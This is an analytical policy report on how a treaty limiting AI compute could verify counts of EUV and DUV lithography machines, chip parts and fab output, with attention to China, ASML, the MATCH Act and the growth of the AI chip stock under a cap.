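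These figures show where the money went but not where the machines ended up, and the new firms may have been equipping their own fabs. The committee writes that Lam "may have" redirected sales, alleges no illegal activity by any of the five companies, and assumes that the data they provided is accurate. It is also a political body with a mandate to look for threats from China, and it favors much wider export bans. Still, it is hard to dispute its basic observation that a list of forbidden buyers is always behind, since a government has to identify a new firm before it can restrict it.

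EUV machines are much less exposed to this trick than DUV machines because ASML has few EUV customers and its engineers go to the fab. Chinese fabs nearly tripled their orders for one older immersion DUV model between 2023 and 2024, officially to make less advanced chips. The same machines can make 7-nanometer processors, and the committee suspects that some went to advanced fabs but documents no case.

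Even the number of DUV machines in China is unclear. IO+ reports that more than 300 ASML systems operate there. That cannot be the full count, because ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024 alone, and the 59% that went to China comes to nearly 250. A treaty that covered DUV would have to start with a census of machines that ASML and its competitors had sold legally for decades.

Apart from rewards for whistleblowers, the committee's remedies all depend on equipment makers, which shows how little the United States can track by itself. The committee wants these companies to sell only to final users, routinely inspect fabs to check what their machines are making, notify the government of exports, and install location trackers where appropriate. The proposed whistleblower rewards would also be open to people inside China.

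### Who would check ASML's list

ASML's list did not satisfy the United States, an ally with more influence over the company than any other foreign government. China would have even less reason to accept it. Under a limit on EUV machines, China would mainly want to know how many were in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and it would be getting that count from a Dutch company that depends on American technology and is subject to some American export rules.

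The dispute is an imperfect test, however, because the United States may have had reasons to prolong the doubt. According to The Economist, some European officials and executives suspected that it wanted to push ASML to move business to America. The United States also never said what evidence would settle the matter, which left ASML trying to prove a negative. Any party to a treaty could do the same, so the treaty would have to specify in advance what an accused party must show, to whom and by when.

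The 1972 arms treaties offer a partial model. They came with a standing commission where American and Soviet officials could raise suspicions in private. The commission could not force either side to admit a violation. American satellites spotted a prohibited radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989, though nobody could deny that the radar existed. The two sides would have much less to discuss about a rumored lithography scanner inside a building unless inspectors could go and look.

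The Dutch government is the obvious first auditor, since it already licenses ASML's exports and has legal power over the company. But it has no power over fabs in Taiwan or Arizona, and neither Washington nor Beijing would regard it as neutral, because ASML is Europe's most valuable company. A joint US-Chinese team, or an international agency with inspectors from both countries, would be more convincing. The inspectors would check the serial numbers in ASML's records against the machines on the factory floor.

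Inspectors should count every machine, because a sample could miss a few absent ones. If five of the 340 machines were missing from their listed places, inspectors who checked 34 at random would have a 41% chance of discovering at least one absence, and those who checked half would have a 97% chance. If only one were missing, the chance would equal the share they checked. A full count is feasible because nearly all the machines stand at about a dozen sites. An owner could hardly move a machine between sites to have it counted twice, because taking it apart and rebuilding it takes too long.

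Even a full count of the listed machines would miss one that was never listed. To find it, auditors would need to check ASML's production against its supplies. The German firm Zeiss is the only supplier of the mirrors, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business without Zeiss's optics. If Zeiss delivered enough mirrors for 60 machines and ASML reported building 55, the auditors would ask where the other mirrors had gone. Some would be spares, so the auditors would also need Zeiss's service records, and Germany would have to consent.

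This gives one company and one midsize country great influence over the treaty. The Netherlands has shown that it resents export rules imposed on it, and Alliancy reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported it against the MATCH Act. Europe's trade commissioner said that controls on allies must be negotiated. This is a problem for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would initially let the United States and China decide where ASML's machines may go. The Netherlands would probably want a seat on the council before it opened ASML's records to either of them.

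ASML also has its own commercial interests. Before Dutch restrictions on some DUV machines took effect, the company sped up shipments of those machines to China, which was legal but angered the Biden administration. Buyers and sellers would have the same incentive to rush shipments before a treaty on EUV. The parties should therefore count the machines on the day they announce negotiations, not when the treaty enters into force.

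China could also deter ASML from cooperating. The Economist reports that China recently introduced rules that let it punish foreign companies for complying with American sanctions or export controls. ASML might be at risk under these rules if it passed data about Chinese fabs to American officials. A treaty signed by China would presumably remove the conflict, but until then ASML has reason to be careful about what it shares.

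### Why parts are harder to follow

Complete EUV machines are easier to track than their parts, because each machine has a serial number, a known address and an owner who would notice if it went missing. A machine has more than 100,000 parts, according to Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China*, and they come from hundreds of suppliers. The 314 machines in use therefore contain more than 30 million. Many parts wear out, so spares constantly move between suppliers, ASML's warehouses and fabs, and one can disappear along the way without stopping any machine.

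Legal trade can also hide parts. ASML still services the DUV machines in Chinese fabs, so it regularly ships components to them, and some of these may also be useful in an EUV machine. ASML's suppliers sell to other customers, and a dealer in a third country can buy used equipment and strip it for parts. American regulators do not seem to have a settled list of parts to watch. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends that they ask the industry which components are critical and update the list every year.

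China has built a prototype EUV machine using old parts obtained through third countries and help from former ASML employees, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in soL Haber's *Çip savaşlarında yeni perde* (2026). The prototype had not produced a working chip when Reuters described it. Checking ASML's list of 340 machines could not have revealed this project, even if the list is entirely accurate, because no listed machine had to go missing.

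Knowledge is even harder to trace. The Economist notes that A.Q. Khan stole blueprints from a Dutch laboratory in the 1970s and used them to start Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. ASML says confidentiality agreements bind its former employees and that it has won court cases over stolen trade secrets, but it cannot control where those employees go to work.

A treaty could track a few parts that are essential and hard to copy. Mirrors are the best candidates. A standard EUV machine has about a dozen, all from Zeiss, so the 340 machines ASML has built needed roughly 4,000. A register of that size is manageable. Zeiss could number each mirror and deliver a replacement only when the old one came back. This would keep the best mirrors from reaching a secret machine through the spare-parts trade, though a state could still make cruder ones itself.

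## Advanced chips made without imported EUV machines

A limit on EUV machines restrains AI only if chipmakers cannot make good enough chips without them. They have been able to do so since 2018, when TSMC began volume production of 7-nanometer chips with DUV immersion machines. SMIC was selling 7-nanometer chips by 2022, and Huawei now relies on SMIC for AI processors. Chinese companies have also begun to build their own lithography machines, which will not appear in ASML's accounts or in customs records.

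### Printing finer lines than the light allows

An immersion machine can print features down to about 38 nanometers in one exposure. Lines and gaps of that width repeat every 76 nanometers, a distance called the pitch. The tightest layers of a 7-nanometer chip need roughly half that pitch or less. Multi-patterning achieves this pitch by building one layer out of several coarser patterns.

The simplest method divides the pattern between two masks:

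1. The lithography machine prints every second line, so the gaps are wide enough for the light to resolve.
2. An etching tool cuts these lines into a hard film beneath the photoresist.
3. The fab coats the wafer again, and the lithography machine prints the missing lines in the gaps.
4. A second etch adds them to the film, and a last one transfers the whole pattern to the layer below.

The second exposure has to land exactly between the lines of the first. Engineers call the accuracy of this placement "overlay". ASML's NXT:1980i, the model China has bought most, has an overlay of 2.5 nanometers when two machines share the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. If the lines and gaps should each be 19 nanometers wide, an error of 2.5 nanometers leaves one gap of 16.5 nanometers and another of 21.5. A gap that is too narrow can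 short-circuit the chip.

Self-aligned patterning avoids most of this problem. The machine prints a set of temporary lines, and another tool covers them with a thin film. An etch then removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the two sides of each line. Once the fab dissolves the temporary lines, two thin walls stand where each one was, at half the original pitch. Repeating the process gives four walls per line and cuts a pitch of 76 nanometers to 19. The walls form long closed loops, so the fab still needs more exposures to cut them into separate wires.

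SemiAnalysis considers this quadruple version the furthest that a chipmaker can economically take DUV. TSMC and SMIC both used it for their 7-nanometer chips. It is also fine enough for TSMC's 5-nanometer generation, whose finest wiring has a pitch of 28 nanometers, well above the 19 nanometers the method can reach.

Making advanced chips without EUV takes more machine time and wastes more chips. A 7-nanometer chip goes through over 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). AEI estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each added exposure also requires its own coating, etching and cleaning, and each of these steps can ruin chips. If 100 extra steps each ruined 0.5% of the remaining good chips on a wafer, together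 they would ruin 39%.

Industry insiders put the yield of the DUV approach at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The AEI cites estimates that SMIC's planned 5-nanometer process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%.

No chipmaker with access to EUV would accept such figures, but a government that badly wants AI chips can pay for twice as many wafers. Multi-patterning makes a violation more expensive without preventing it, at least at 7 nanometers. Whether SMIC can go much further is in dispute. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the same publication that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their current tools, whereas the AEI expects a 5-nanometer process to give Huawei a secure supply of near-frontier chips. SMIC has been trying for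 years without reaching a viable yield, which supports Dai's view for now.

### What the imported machines make

Huawei reportedly shipped about 800,000 Ascend AI accelerators in 2025. Most of them contained dies that TSMC had made before American sanctions cut off the supply, so the total is a poor measure of Chinese manufacturing. Output in 2026 will be a better measure as that stockpile runs out. Huawei's target for the year is 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 of its two-die 910C accelerators, each of which has about four-fifths of an H100's speed on paper. Actual output could easily be half the target. The AEI puts China's current output at 1% to 2% of what the American-led industry produces.

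A shortage of lithography machines does not explain why the output is so small. The fullest count of China's machines is in a September 2026 report from the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank, by Nicholas Brown, a former export-control official, and Saif Khan. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* gives the report's total as about 343 ASML immersion machines imported by Chinese-owned fabs between 2012 and early 2026, including about 270 NXT:1980i machines, 28 better models and 45 older ones. About 90 arrived in 2024 and 89 in 2025, at a cost of more than $13 billion.

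CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i could support production of more than 100,000 Ascend 910C equivalents a year, if the fab has all the other tools it needs. A rough calculation gives a similar result. The AEI puts the machine's theoretical limit at 2.4 million exposures a year. At half that rate and 80 exposures per wafer, it could process 15,000 wafers a year. At 60 dies per wafer and a 40% yield, that comes to 360,000 good dies, enough for 180,000 accelerators with two dies each.

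At CTS's rate, eight machines could meet Huawei's entire 2026 target. Even if that rate is five times too high, forty would be enough. Most of the other machines make memory, phone processors and older kinds of chip. Production of AI chips probably depends more on yields, other restricted tools and high-bandwidth memory, which the AEI lists as one of China's three bottlenecks, along with logic chips and packaging. These constraints can ease without any new lithography machines. If China devoted all 270 NXT:1980i machines to the 910C, they could make 27 million a year, or about twenty times the computing power that China's own chips now provide. China has far too little memory and too few other tools to do that, but a treaty that ignored DUV machines would not limit this potential capacity.

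The import figures are uncertain. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody can reconstruct them from ASML's published accounts, which give only worldwide sales of immersion machines (129 in 2024 and 131 in 2025). The AEI also arrives at about 90 for 2024, but it multiplied the world total by a reported Chinese share of 70%, so the two estimates may not be independent. CTS leaves out foreign-owned fabs in China and does not subtract machines that owners have retired or resold. The total shows the rough scale of the purchases but is far too imprecise for a treaty declaration.

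It is also hard to tell which machines make advanced chips. Ball (2025) told a congressional hearing that Chinese buyers stockpile machines licensed for older chips or divert them to advanced lines. CTS describes three ways to divert a machine. A company can upgrade the line where the machine is installed, move the machine or its key parts to a restricted fab, or send half-finished wafers from one fab to another so that each does part of the work. The third doesn't require moving any machines, and the bridge between SMIC's two buildings would make it easy.

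### Machines built in China

A Reuters investigation in December 2025 revealed China's prototype EUV machine, which relies on second-hand parts. According to TrendForce, engineers completed it in early 2025, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) reports that about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble foreign components, with bonuses for success, and that intermediary companies hide who is buying the parts. People in the project said it would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees.

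Later claims have gone further without good evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year, but no primary source confirmed it. The city of Hangzhou has also promoted a machine that draws patterns with an electron beam, with a claimed line width of 8 nanometers. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that such a machine is far too slow for volume production because it draws the circuit point by point.

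Chinese DUV machines are closer to use. SMIC began testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the toolmaker SiCarrier, in September 2025. In July 2026 a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, started production with teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, China's oldest lithography firm. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, identified the company. Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Twenty machines would be less than a quarter of the number China imported in each of the previous two years. Reuters' source said the machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's.

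Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out in response that a toolmaker can build a handful of machines long before a chipmaker can run thousands of wafers through them with good overlay, speed and reliability. ASML had EUV machines of some kind from 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV commercially until 2019.

AI Futures Project bases a forecast on ASML's history, matching Yuliangsheng's machine to what ASML had in 2007. ASML took another eight years to build a machine good enough for 7-nanometer chips, and TSMC took three more to produce such chips in volume. Adding eight to eleven years to 2025 gives a forecast of 2033 to 2036. A second method compares the two industries from their beginnings and gives a wider range. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that UBS analysts looked at patents and concluded that China's lithography program was roughly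 where ASML's had been in 2004.

| Forecast | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
| The Next Web, on UBS | Machines in high-volume production in 2028–2031 | No match for ASML's best this decade |
| Dylan Patel | Made entirely in China by 2030 | Pre-commercial by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Volume production of 7-nanometer chips in 2032–2038 | Volume production of 5-nanometer chips in 2037–2044 |

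The DUV forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because a machine that prints 28-nanometer chips in volume would meet UBS's milestone but not AI Futures Project's. All the DUV and EUV forecasts rest on thin evidence, since only one company has ever brought EUV to market. China can skip ASML's dead ends, and it has more state money and a far larger market for AI chips. But its parts suppliers and chipmakers have less experience than ASML's did. AI Futures Project's dates are a sensible starting point for commercial production, though DUV is more likely than EUV to arrive ahead of them.

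A treaty violator could manage with a less productive EUV machine than a commercial chipmaker needs. If a crude machine exposed ten wafers an hour and worked half the time, and each wafer needed 14 exposures and yielded 20 good chips, it would produce over 60,000 H100-sized processors a year. That is more than Knaan Harpaz's minimum for frontier training. China's prototype has not yet made a chip, but getting from a first working chip to that level of output could take much less time than getting from a first chip to a profitable product.

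### What outsiders could still notice

If a country builds a lithography machine and uses it at home, the machine never crosses a border, so outsiders would have to look for its inputs, its makers and the chips it produces.

Some inputs still come from abroad. DonanımHaber's *Çin'den ASML'ye meydan okuma*, a Turkish summary of reporting by The Information, says most components of the new DUV machines are Chinese but some critical ones come from Japan. Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresists that DUV machines use, according to AI Futures Project. A sudden rise in orders for EUV photoresist from a country with no declared EUV machines would be a strong warning sign. This evidence will become less useful as domestic suppliers improve, and a small secret program could stockpile what it needs.

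Companies also leave records. Aishengna has no website, but corporate filings revealed its two state-owned shareholders and its capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and recruitment notices helped show that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. Even so, the first report to name Aishengna came almost three years after its founding in August 2023, and the press did not report on the EUV prototype until most of a year after it was completed. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner, but a government relying on public sources would have faced these delays.

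Finished chips can show what a country's fabs can make. In 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights discovered SMIC's 7-nanometer process by taking apart a chip from a Bitcoin-mining machine. Analysts can measure a chip's features this way, but they cannot reliably tell who built the machine that printed them. A military program also would not sell its chips, so outsiders could not buy them to take apart.

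Researchers at Tsinghua University want to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 meters in circumference. A ring of this size is only 32 to 48 meters across and would fit inside a factory hall, so satellites would be of limited help in finding one.

Announcements are a poor guide as well. CSIS observes that Chinese local governments and companies exaggerate progress to win recognition and money from Beijing. Under a treaty they would have an incentive to understate it, so the exaggerated claims would probably stop. AI Futures Project recommends watching whether domestic machines enter fabs and process real wafers, which is the best sign of volume production but is almost impossible to see from outside the fab.

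### The MATCH Act

The United States is already trying to extend its own limit from EUV to DUV. According to Tom's Hardware, the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would ban exports of immersion machines to anyone in China and place special restrictions on five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC. If the Netherlands and Japan did not adopt equivalent rules in time, Washington would impose them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to foreign goods that depend on American technology. The rule could apply to ASML's machines because their light sources come from Cymer, its subsidiary in California.

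The MATCH Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had become the last leading lawmaker to agree to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text of the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law unless the White House gets it removed.

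Lawmakers weakened one important provision. Earlier versions would have barred ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current version would let it do so with American permission. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, which opposes the bill, the House gave allies 240 days, while the Senate gave them 150 with one possible 90-day extension, for a maximum of 240.

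Supporters of controls on lithography machines argue that these are the tools China will find hardest to replace, so the controls will last longest. Brown told ChinaTalk that CTS estimates what China could produce if it solved every other problem. Even if China used all its current machines for AI chips, it could not match American production through 2035 and would reach something like a tenth of it. If China kept importing machines at the rate of 2024 and 2025, it could approach parity in about ten years, under assumptions favorable to it. China's current machines could already make far more AI chips than it makes today, so the estimate of a tenth implies an enormous increase in American production. The estimate supports a ban as a way to preserve a lead, but it does not show that a ban would keep China's computing power small in absolute terms.

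The AEI wants Congress to go further and restrict machines by what they can do instead of what buyers say they will make with them. Its proposal would deny nearly all advanced lithography exports to China by default and end servicing. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) argues that ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months and that China's machines would deteriorate significantly within a year without it. Requiring permission for servicing could have the same effect, but only if officials refuse it.

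The Dutch government has rejected the bill because it regards export controls as a national decision and prefers to judge licenses case by case. IO+ reports that the government also fears the bill would harm European industry and speed up Chinese toolmaking. The government weakens its position by not explaining publicly how it chooses which Chinese fabs may receive a machine, though it approved many of the recent exports. Prime Minister Jetten planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

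ASML's objection is partly financial. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by slightly more. Revenue from China also pays for research that keeps ASML ahead. Other industries would suffer too. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new machines.

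Beijing has protested against Dutch controls since 2023 and can retaliate. In April 2026 it issued supply-chain security rules that combine its export controls and anti-sanctions laws, and CSIS expects the bill to lead Beijing to use those rules. China has already restricted exports of critical minerals that Western manufacturers need.

The most serious objection is that a ban would help the Chinese toolmakers it is supposed to hold back. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, as foreign controls tightened. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous lithography specialist @lithos_graphein (2026) asks what will happen to about 350 machines in China if ASML has to abandon them. According to the Hindustan Times, his answer is that Aishengna would probably take them over, hire ASML's local staff,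 dismantle some of the machines and mine their data.

CNAS replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency for over a decade and that one more ban will not change that goal. It adds that China's few lithography experts would have to split their time between repairing old machines and developing new ones. This argument is more persuasive about the Chinese state than about its chipmakers. SMEE has had government support since 2002 and still sells hardly any advanced machines, mainly because fabs that could buy from ASML did so. One Chinese executive said in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic lithography machine. A ban would give Aishengna the customers and test wafers that SMEE never had. It would probably reduce China's output in the next few years and lead to a good domestic machine sooner, and nobody has a reliable estimate of which effect is larger.

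### Wording a threshold

All sides in this dispute assume China would remain outside the rule. A treaty would need China's consent and would have to bind Chinese toolmakers as well as ASML's customers. A treaty that only banned shipments between countries would give China the same incentive to build machines at home as the MATCH Act does, and those machines would be legal.

Export controls have defined what they cover in several ways. A list of forbidden companies misses new firms and unlisted buyers. A rule based on process nodes depends on what a fab says it makes, and the same immersion machine can print 28-nanometer or 7-nanometer chips. Precise technical limits work better, but buyers then choose the best machine the limits still allow. Dutch rules in 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometers or less when a single machine prints both patterns. The NXT:1980i is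 rated at 1.6 nanometers, and China bought about 180 of them in the next two years.

A better clause might require each party to declare every machine that can print features of 45 nanometers or smaller in a single exposure, at a speed of one wafer an hour or more, and to keep the total within an agreed number. It would cover these machines regardless of who built them or what they are printing.

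The figure of 45 nanometers separates immersion machines from older ones. The formula for the smallest printable feature gives 36 nanometers for immersion machines and at least 48 for DUV machines without water, whose aperture cannot exceed 1. A fab could in theory print finer features even on those older machines by adding patterning steps, so the treaty would need a regular technical review. The definition should not include overlay, because owners can improve it after delivery. The speed requirement excludes electron-beam machines that need many hours for one wafer, but it covers a crude EUV prototype. At exactly one wafer an hour, with the same 14 exposures and 20 good chips per wafer as in the example above, a machine running nonstop could produce about 12,500 H100-sized processors a year.

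The parties could hardly ban everything this clause covers, since immersion machines also print memory and most of the chips in phones. They would have to set a ceiling and include key parts and upgrades. Inspectors would then have many more machines to count, since there are probably well over a thousand immersion machines in total, compared with 314 EUV machines in use worldwide. ASML sold 260 immersion machines in 2024 and 2025 alone. At CTS's rate, about a dozen hidden immersion machines would make chips with as much computing power in a year as five machine-years of EUV, the amount suggested earlier as a significant violation. Inspectors would therefore need a count accurate to about 1%, across many more fabs.

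Even an accurate count of immersion machines would miss the easiest violation, in which a chipmaker keeps every listed machine in its declared place but switches some from car chips to AI processors. Detecting this requires someone inside the fab who can see what it prints, or a separate limit on the AI chips it produces. The evidence from China suggests that if the threshold covers DUV, rivals cannot check the limit mostly from outside.

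## How AI computing grows under a cap on fabs

AI computing would still grow even if the parties agreed on good definitions and every fab and lithography machine stayed within the limit. Chipmakers can get more AI chips out of the fabs they have, and each year's chips add to those already running in data centers.

In 2025, AI computing output grew much faster than the number of EUV lithography machines. ASML's sales imply that the number of machines in use rose by about a fifth. Companies installed 2.7 times as much new AI computing power as in 2024, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips. AI computing produced per machine therefore more than doubled. Machines delivered earlier and still reaching full speed in 2025 can explain only a small part of that increase.

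### More AI chips from the same fabs

Chipmakers can increase AI chip output most by moving wafers from other products to AI. Dylan Patel estimates that the AI data centers the United States was expected to add in 2026 need a little over a fifth of the world's EUV machines. If AI's share rose from a fifth to a half, AI chip output would more than double without any new machines. If AI took all the capacity, leaving none for new phones or ordinary computers, output would rise to about 4.5 times its original level.

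Memory makers are already moving capacity in this way. SK Hynix converted a fab in Cheongju from NAND, the flash memory that stores files, to DRAM, which high-bandwidth memory is made of. Samsung is cutting NAND production in South Korea while it expands production of the type of DRAM that its next generation of high-bandwidth memory needs. TrendForce cites a report that Samsung's plant in Xi'an, China, will probably make up for the lost NAND production. A cap that covered only leading-edge fabs would allow many more such swaps, because older fabs outside the cap could take over ordinary products and free the capped fabs for AI.

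Yield usually improves with practice, even if no new fabs are built. If a fab gets 50 good H100-sized chips from a wafer instead of 40, its output rises by 25%. SMIC's yields are reportedly about half the usual level, so it could in principle double its output of good chips from the same number of wafers.

Faster lithography machines can also raise chip output under a cap on fabs. ASML rates its current standard EUV model as 44% faster than the previous one. A fab's output rises by that much only if lithography was limiting it and the fab's other tools can keep pace.

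How much a newer process increases AI computing depends on what is capped. TSMC claimed that its 3-nanometer process fits up to 70% more logic transistors in a given area than its 5-nanometer process. But by one estimate it also needs 80% more EUV layers, so each EUV machine finishes far fewer wafers. Switching to the newer process would therefore increase AI computing under a limit on buildings or wafer starts, but might add almost nothing under a limit on EUV machines, though the chips would use less electricity.

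Chip designers can also get more computing power from the same manufacturing process. Nvidia's B200 belongs to the same 5-nanometer generation as the H100 and is about 2.3 times as fast at calculations with 8-bit numbers. However, it contains two dies, each about as big as the H100's, so the gain per wafer is only about 14%. The B200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which doubles its speed again on work that tolerates low precision. The usual statistics omit that gain because Epoch AI compares chips by their speed with numbers of 8 bits or more (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*).

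Memory and packaging can limit the supply of finished AI chips even when processor fabs have spare capacity. The memory maker SK Hynix's latest order alone will more than double the number of EUV machines it had in 2025. Packaging plants need no EUV machines, so TSMC could keep building these plants under most versions of a fab limit. If a packaging shortage was limiting AI chip output when the cap began, output could jump a year or two later without any change at a processor fab.

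If AI's share rose to one half, that and the gains above from yield, machine speed and chip design would together multiply output by about 4.6. Some of that growth has already happened, since Nvidia has moved on from the H100 and many fabs run ASML's latest machines. After the cap begins, output would more plausibly double or triple over several years.

### Running a fab or upgrading it

A treaty could try to prevent much of this by letting fabs operate but not expand or upgrade. The United States adopted that policy in 2025 for foreign-owned fabs in China. Until then, Samsung and SK Hynix had "validated end-user" status, which let their Chinese fabs import most American chipmaking tools without individual licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended that status in August. BIS said it intended to license what the companies needed to operate their existing fabs, but nothing that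 would expand capacity or upgrade technology (*Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025).

That distinction appears only in the announcement. The legal text, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removes three companies from the list of validated end users, effective December 31, 2025. They are the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix, and Intel's former subsidiary in Dalian, whose plant now belongs to SK Hynix. The text does not define operating, expanding or upgrading a fab. BIS expected about 1,000 additional license applications a year, so its officials would have to apply the distinction to each shipment separately.

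The US government softened the change before it took effect. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported that both companies had received licenses for all of 2026. Chia-Han Lee of the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reported that TSMC got a one-year license for its Chinese fabs, including the one in Nanjing.

Three of the Korean-owned fabs show what happened next.

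SK Hynix makes more than a third of its DRAM at its plant in Wuxi, China. By January 2026 it had moved about 90% of the plant's 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month to the newer 1a generation of DRAM, according to a Korean news report reproduced by SemiWiki (2026). Making 1a DRAM requires EUV lithography machines, which China cannot import, so SK Hynix does the EUV step in South Korea and the rest in Wuxi. The company had announced the conversion two years earlier and finished it just as the new licensing system began.

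NAND makers stack memory cells in layers, so more layers usually mean more storage per wafer. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Advances Xi’an to 236-Layer NAND* (2026) says Samsung has completed the first phase of a move from 128 layers to 236 at its Xi'an fab and plans a second move to 286. Full production of the 286-layer version is due in 2027.

SK Hynix built a second cleanroom in Dalian in 2023 and left it empty. The company now wants to install tools there, and argues that this would not be an expansion because the floor space already exists. American officials have resisted. According to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), the Commerce Department had neither granted nor formally refused the license by early November 2026.

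Whether a fab has expanded depends on what the rule measures. None of the three fabs has grown in cleanroom area. Filling the Dalian cleanroom clearly increases wafer starts, while the conversions at Wuxi and Xi'an need not add any wafers. Only a measure of how much data the finished wafers can store would count all three fabs as having expanded. For AI processors, the equivalent would be total computing power, which outsiders cannot measure from a fab's exterior.

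The Wuxi fab also shows a weakness in country-by-country ceilings on EUV machines. China has no EUV machines, but the fab produces memory that requires EUV because partly finished wafers can be sent to South Korea for that step, which is easier than moving a 180-tonne machine across a border. A treaty could count the EUV step against South Korea's ceiling, but it would still have to specify which country's output includes the finished chips.

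Spending on the Korean-owned fabs in China rose while Washington was tightening the rules. TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026) reports that investment rose by 67.5% at Xi'an, 102% at Wuxi and 52% at Dalian in 2025. SK Hynix also sent tools from its Korean plants to China and moved aging ones back. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that both companies were increasing spending on equipment to upgrade their Chinese NAND lines through 2027. The policy has not frozen these fabs at the technology they had in August 2025. The companies may have brought in some tools before the deadline, may use others that need no American license, or may have permission for work that officials regard as ordinary operation.

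A fab that doesn't upgrade also loses business. Dalian makes NAND with 192 layers, whereas SK Hynix's newest has 321 and a Chinese competitor is mass-producing 294. When SK Hynix bought the plant, China's competition regulator required it to keep producing certain storage drives. The company therefore has to maintain output, and it wants better technology so that it can sell what it makes. Owners in this position have an incentive to describe an upgrade as maintenance, and the description is sometimes partly true, because the only available replacement for a worn-out tool may be a better model.

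The American government also has conflicting aims. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, wants to spend about $45 billion on two fabs in New York and says it needs more revenue from Dalian to pay for them. Its executives have met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. Lee (2026) warns in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington may put heavy costs on the companies whose investment it is trying to attract. A Chinese state newspaper used the dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

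Washington has advantages that a treaty's members would lack. It can refuse the tools, the owners come from an allied country, and they explain their plans in their license applications. Even so, more than a year passed before a dispute arose over whether equipping an empty room counts as expansion, and it remains unsettled. The parties to a treaty should choose a measurable limit before it takes effect, such as a fixed number of wafer starts on each named process, and accept that inspectors will have to check it.

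### How the stock keeps growing

Even if a treaty froze yearly output completely, AI computing would not stop growing at once, because companies retire only some of their old chips each year:

next year's stock = (1 − retirement rate) × this year's stock + new chips

Suppose there are 100 AI chips in use, a cap on fabs holds output at 50 chips a year, and owners retire 20% of their chips each year. In the first year, they retire 20 chips and add 50, for a total of 130. In the second, they retire 26 and add 50, for 154, and after three years they have about 173. Growth slows because a larger stock loses more chips each year. The stock approaches a ceiling of 250, two and a half times its starting size, where retirements would equal the 50 new chips each year.

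The ceiling is yearly output divided by the retirement rate, so it does not depend on the starting stock. This is a reason to restrict fabs and machines, even though such limits affect the stock slowly. Notes to a draft treaty on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It, recommend stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips for a similar reason, since chips last only a few years but a factory can supply new ones for many.

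Real estimates give faster growth than the example. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. That total tripled during 2025, so chips sold that year supplied about 13 million of the 20 million, or two-thirds, compared with half in the example.

A freeze could not start in the past, so the table below also shows the effect of freezing output at its 2026 level. Epoch AI expects the stock to grow two- to threefold in 2026. The 2026 columns use the two ends of this range and ignore retirements before the freeze. All figures outside the first column are in millions of H100-equivalents, and the retirement rate is 20% throughout.

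| | Example | Frozen at 2025 output | Frozen at 2026 output, stock doubled | Frozen at 2026 output, stock tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock when the freeze begins | 100 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| New chips each year | 50 | 13 | 20 | 40 |
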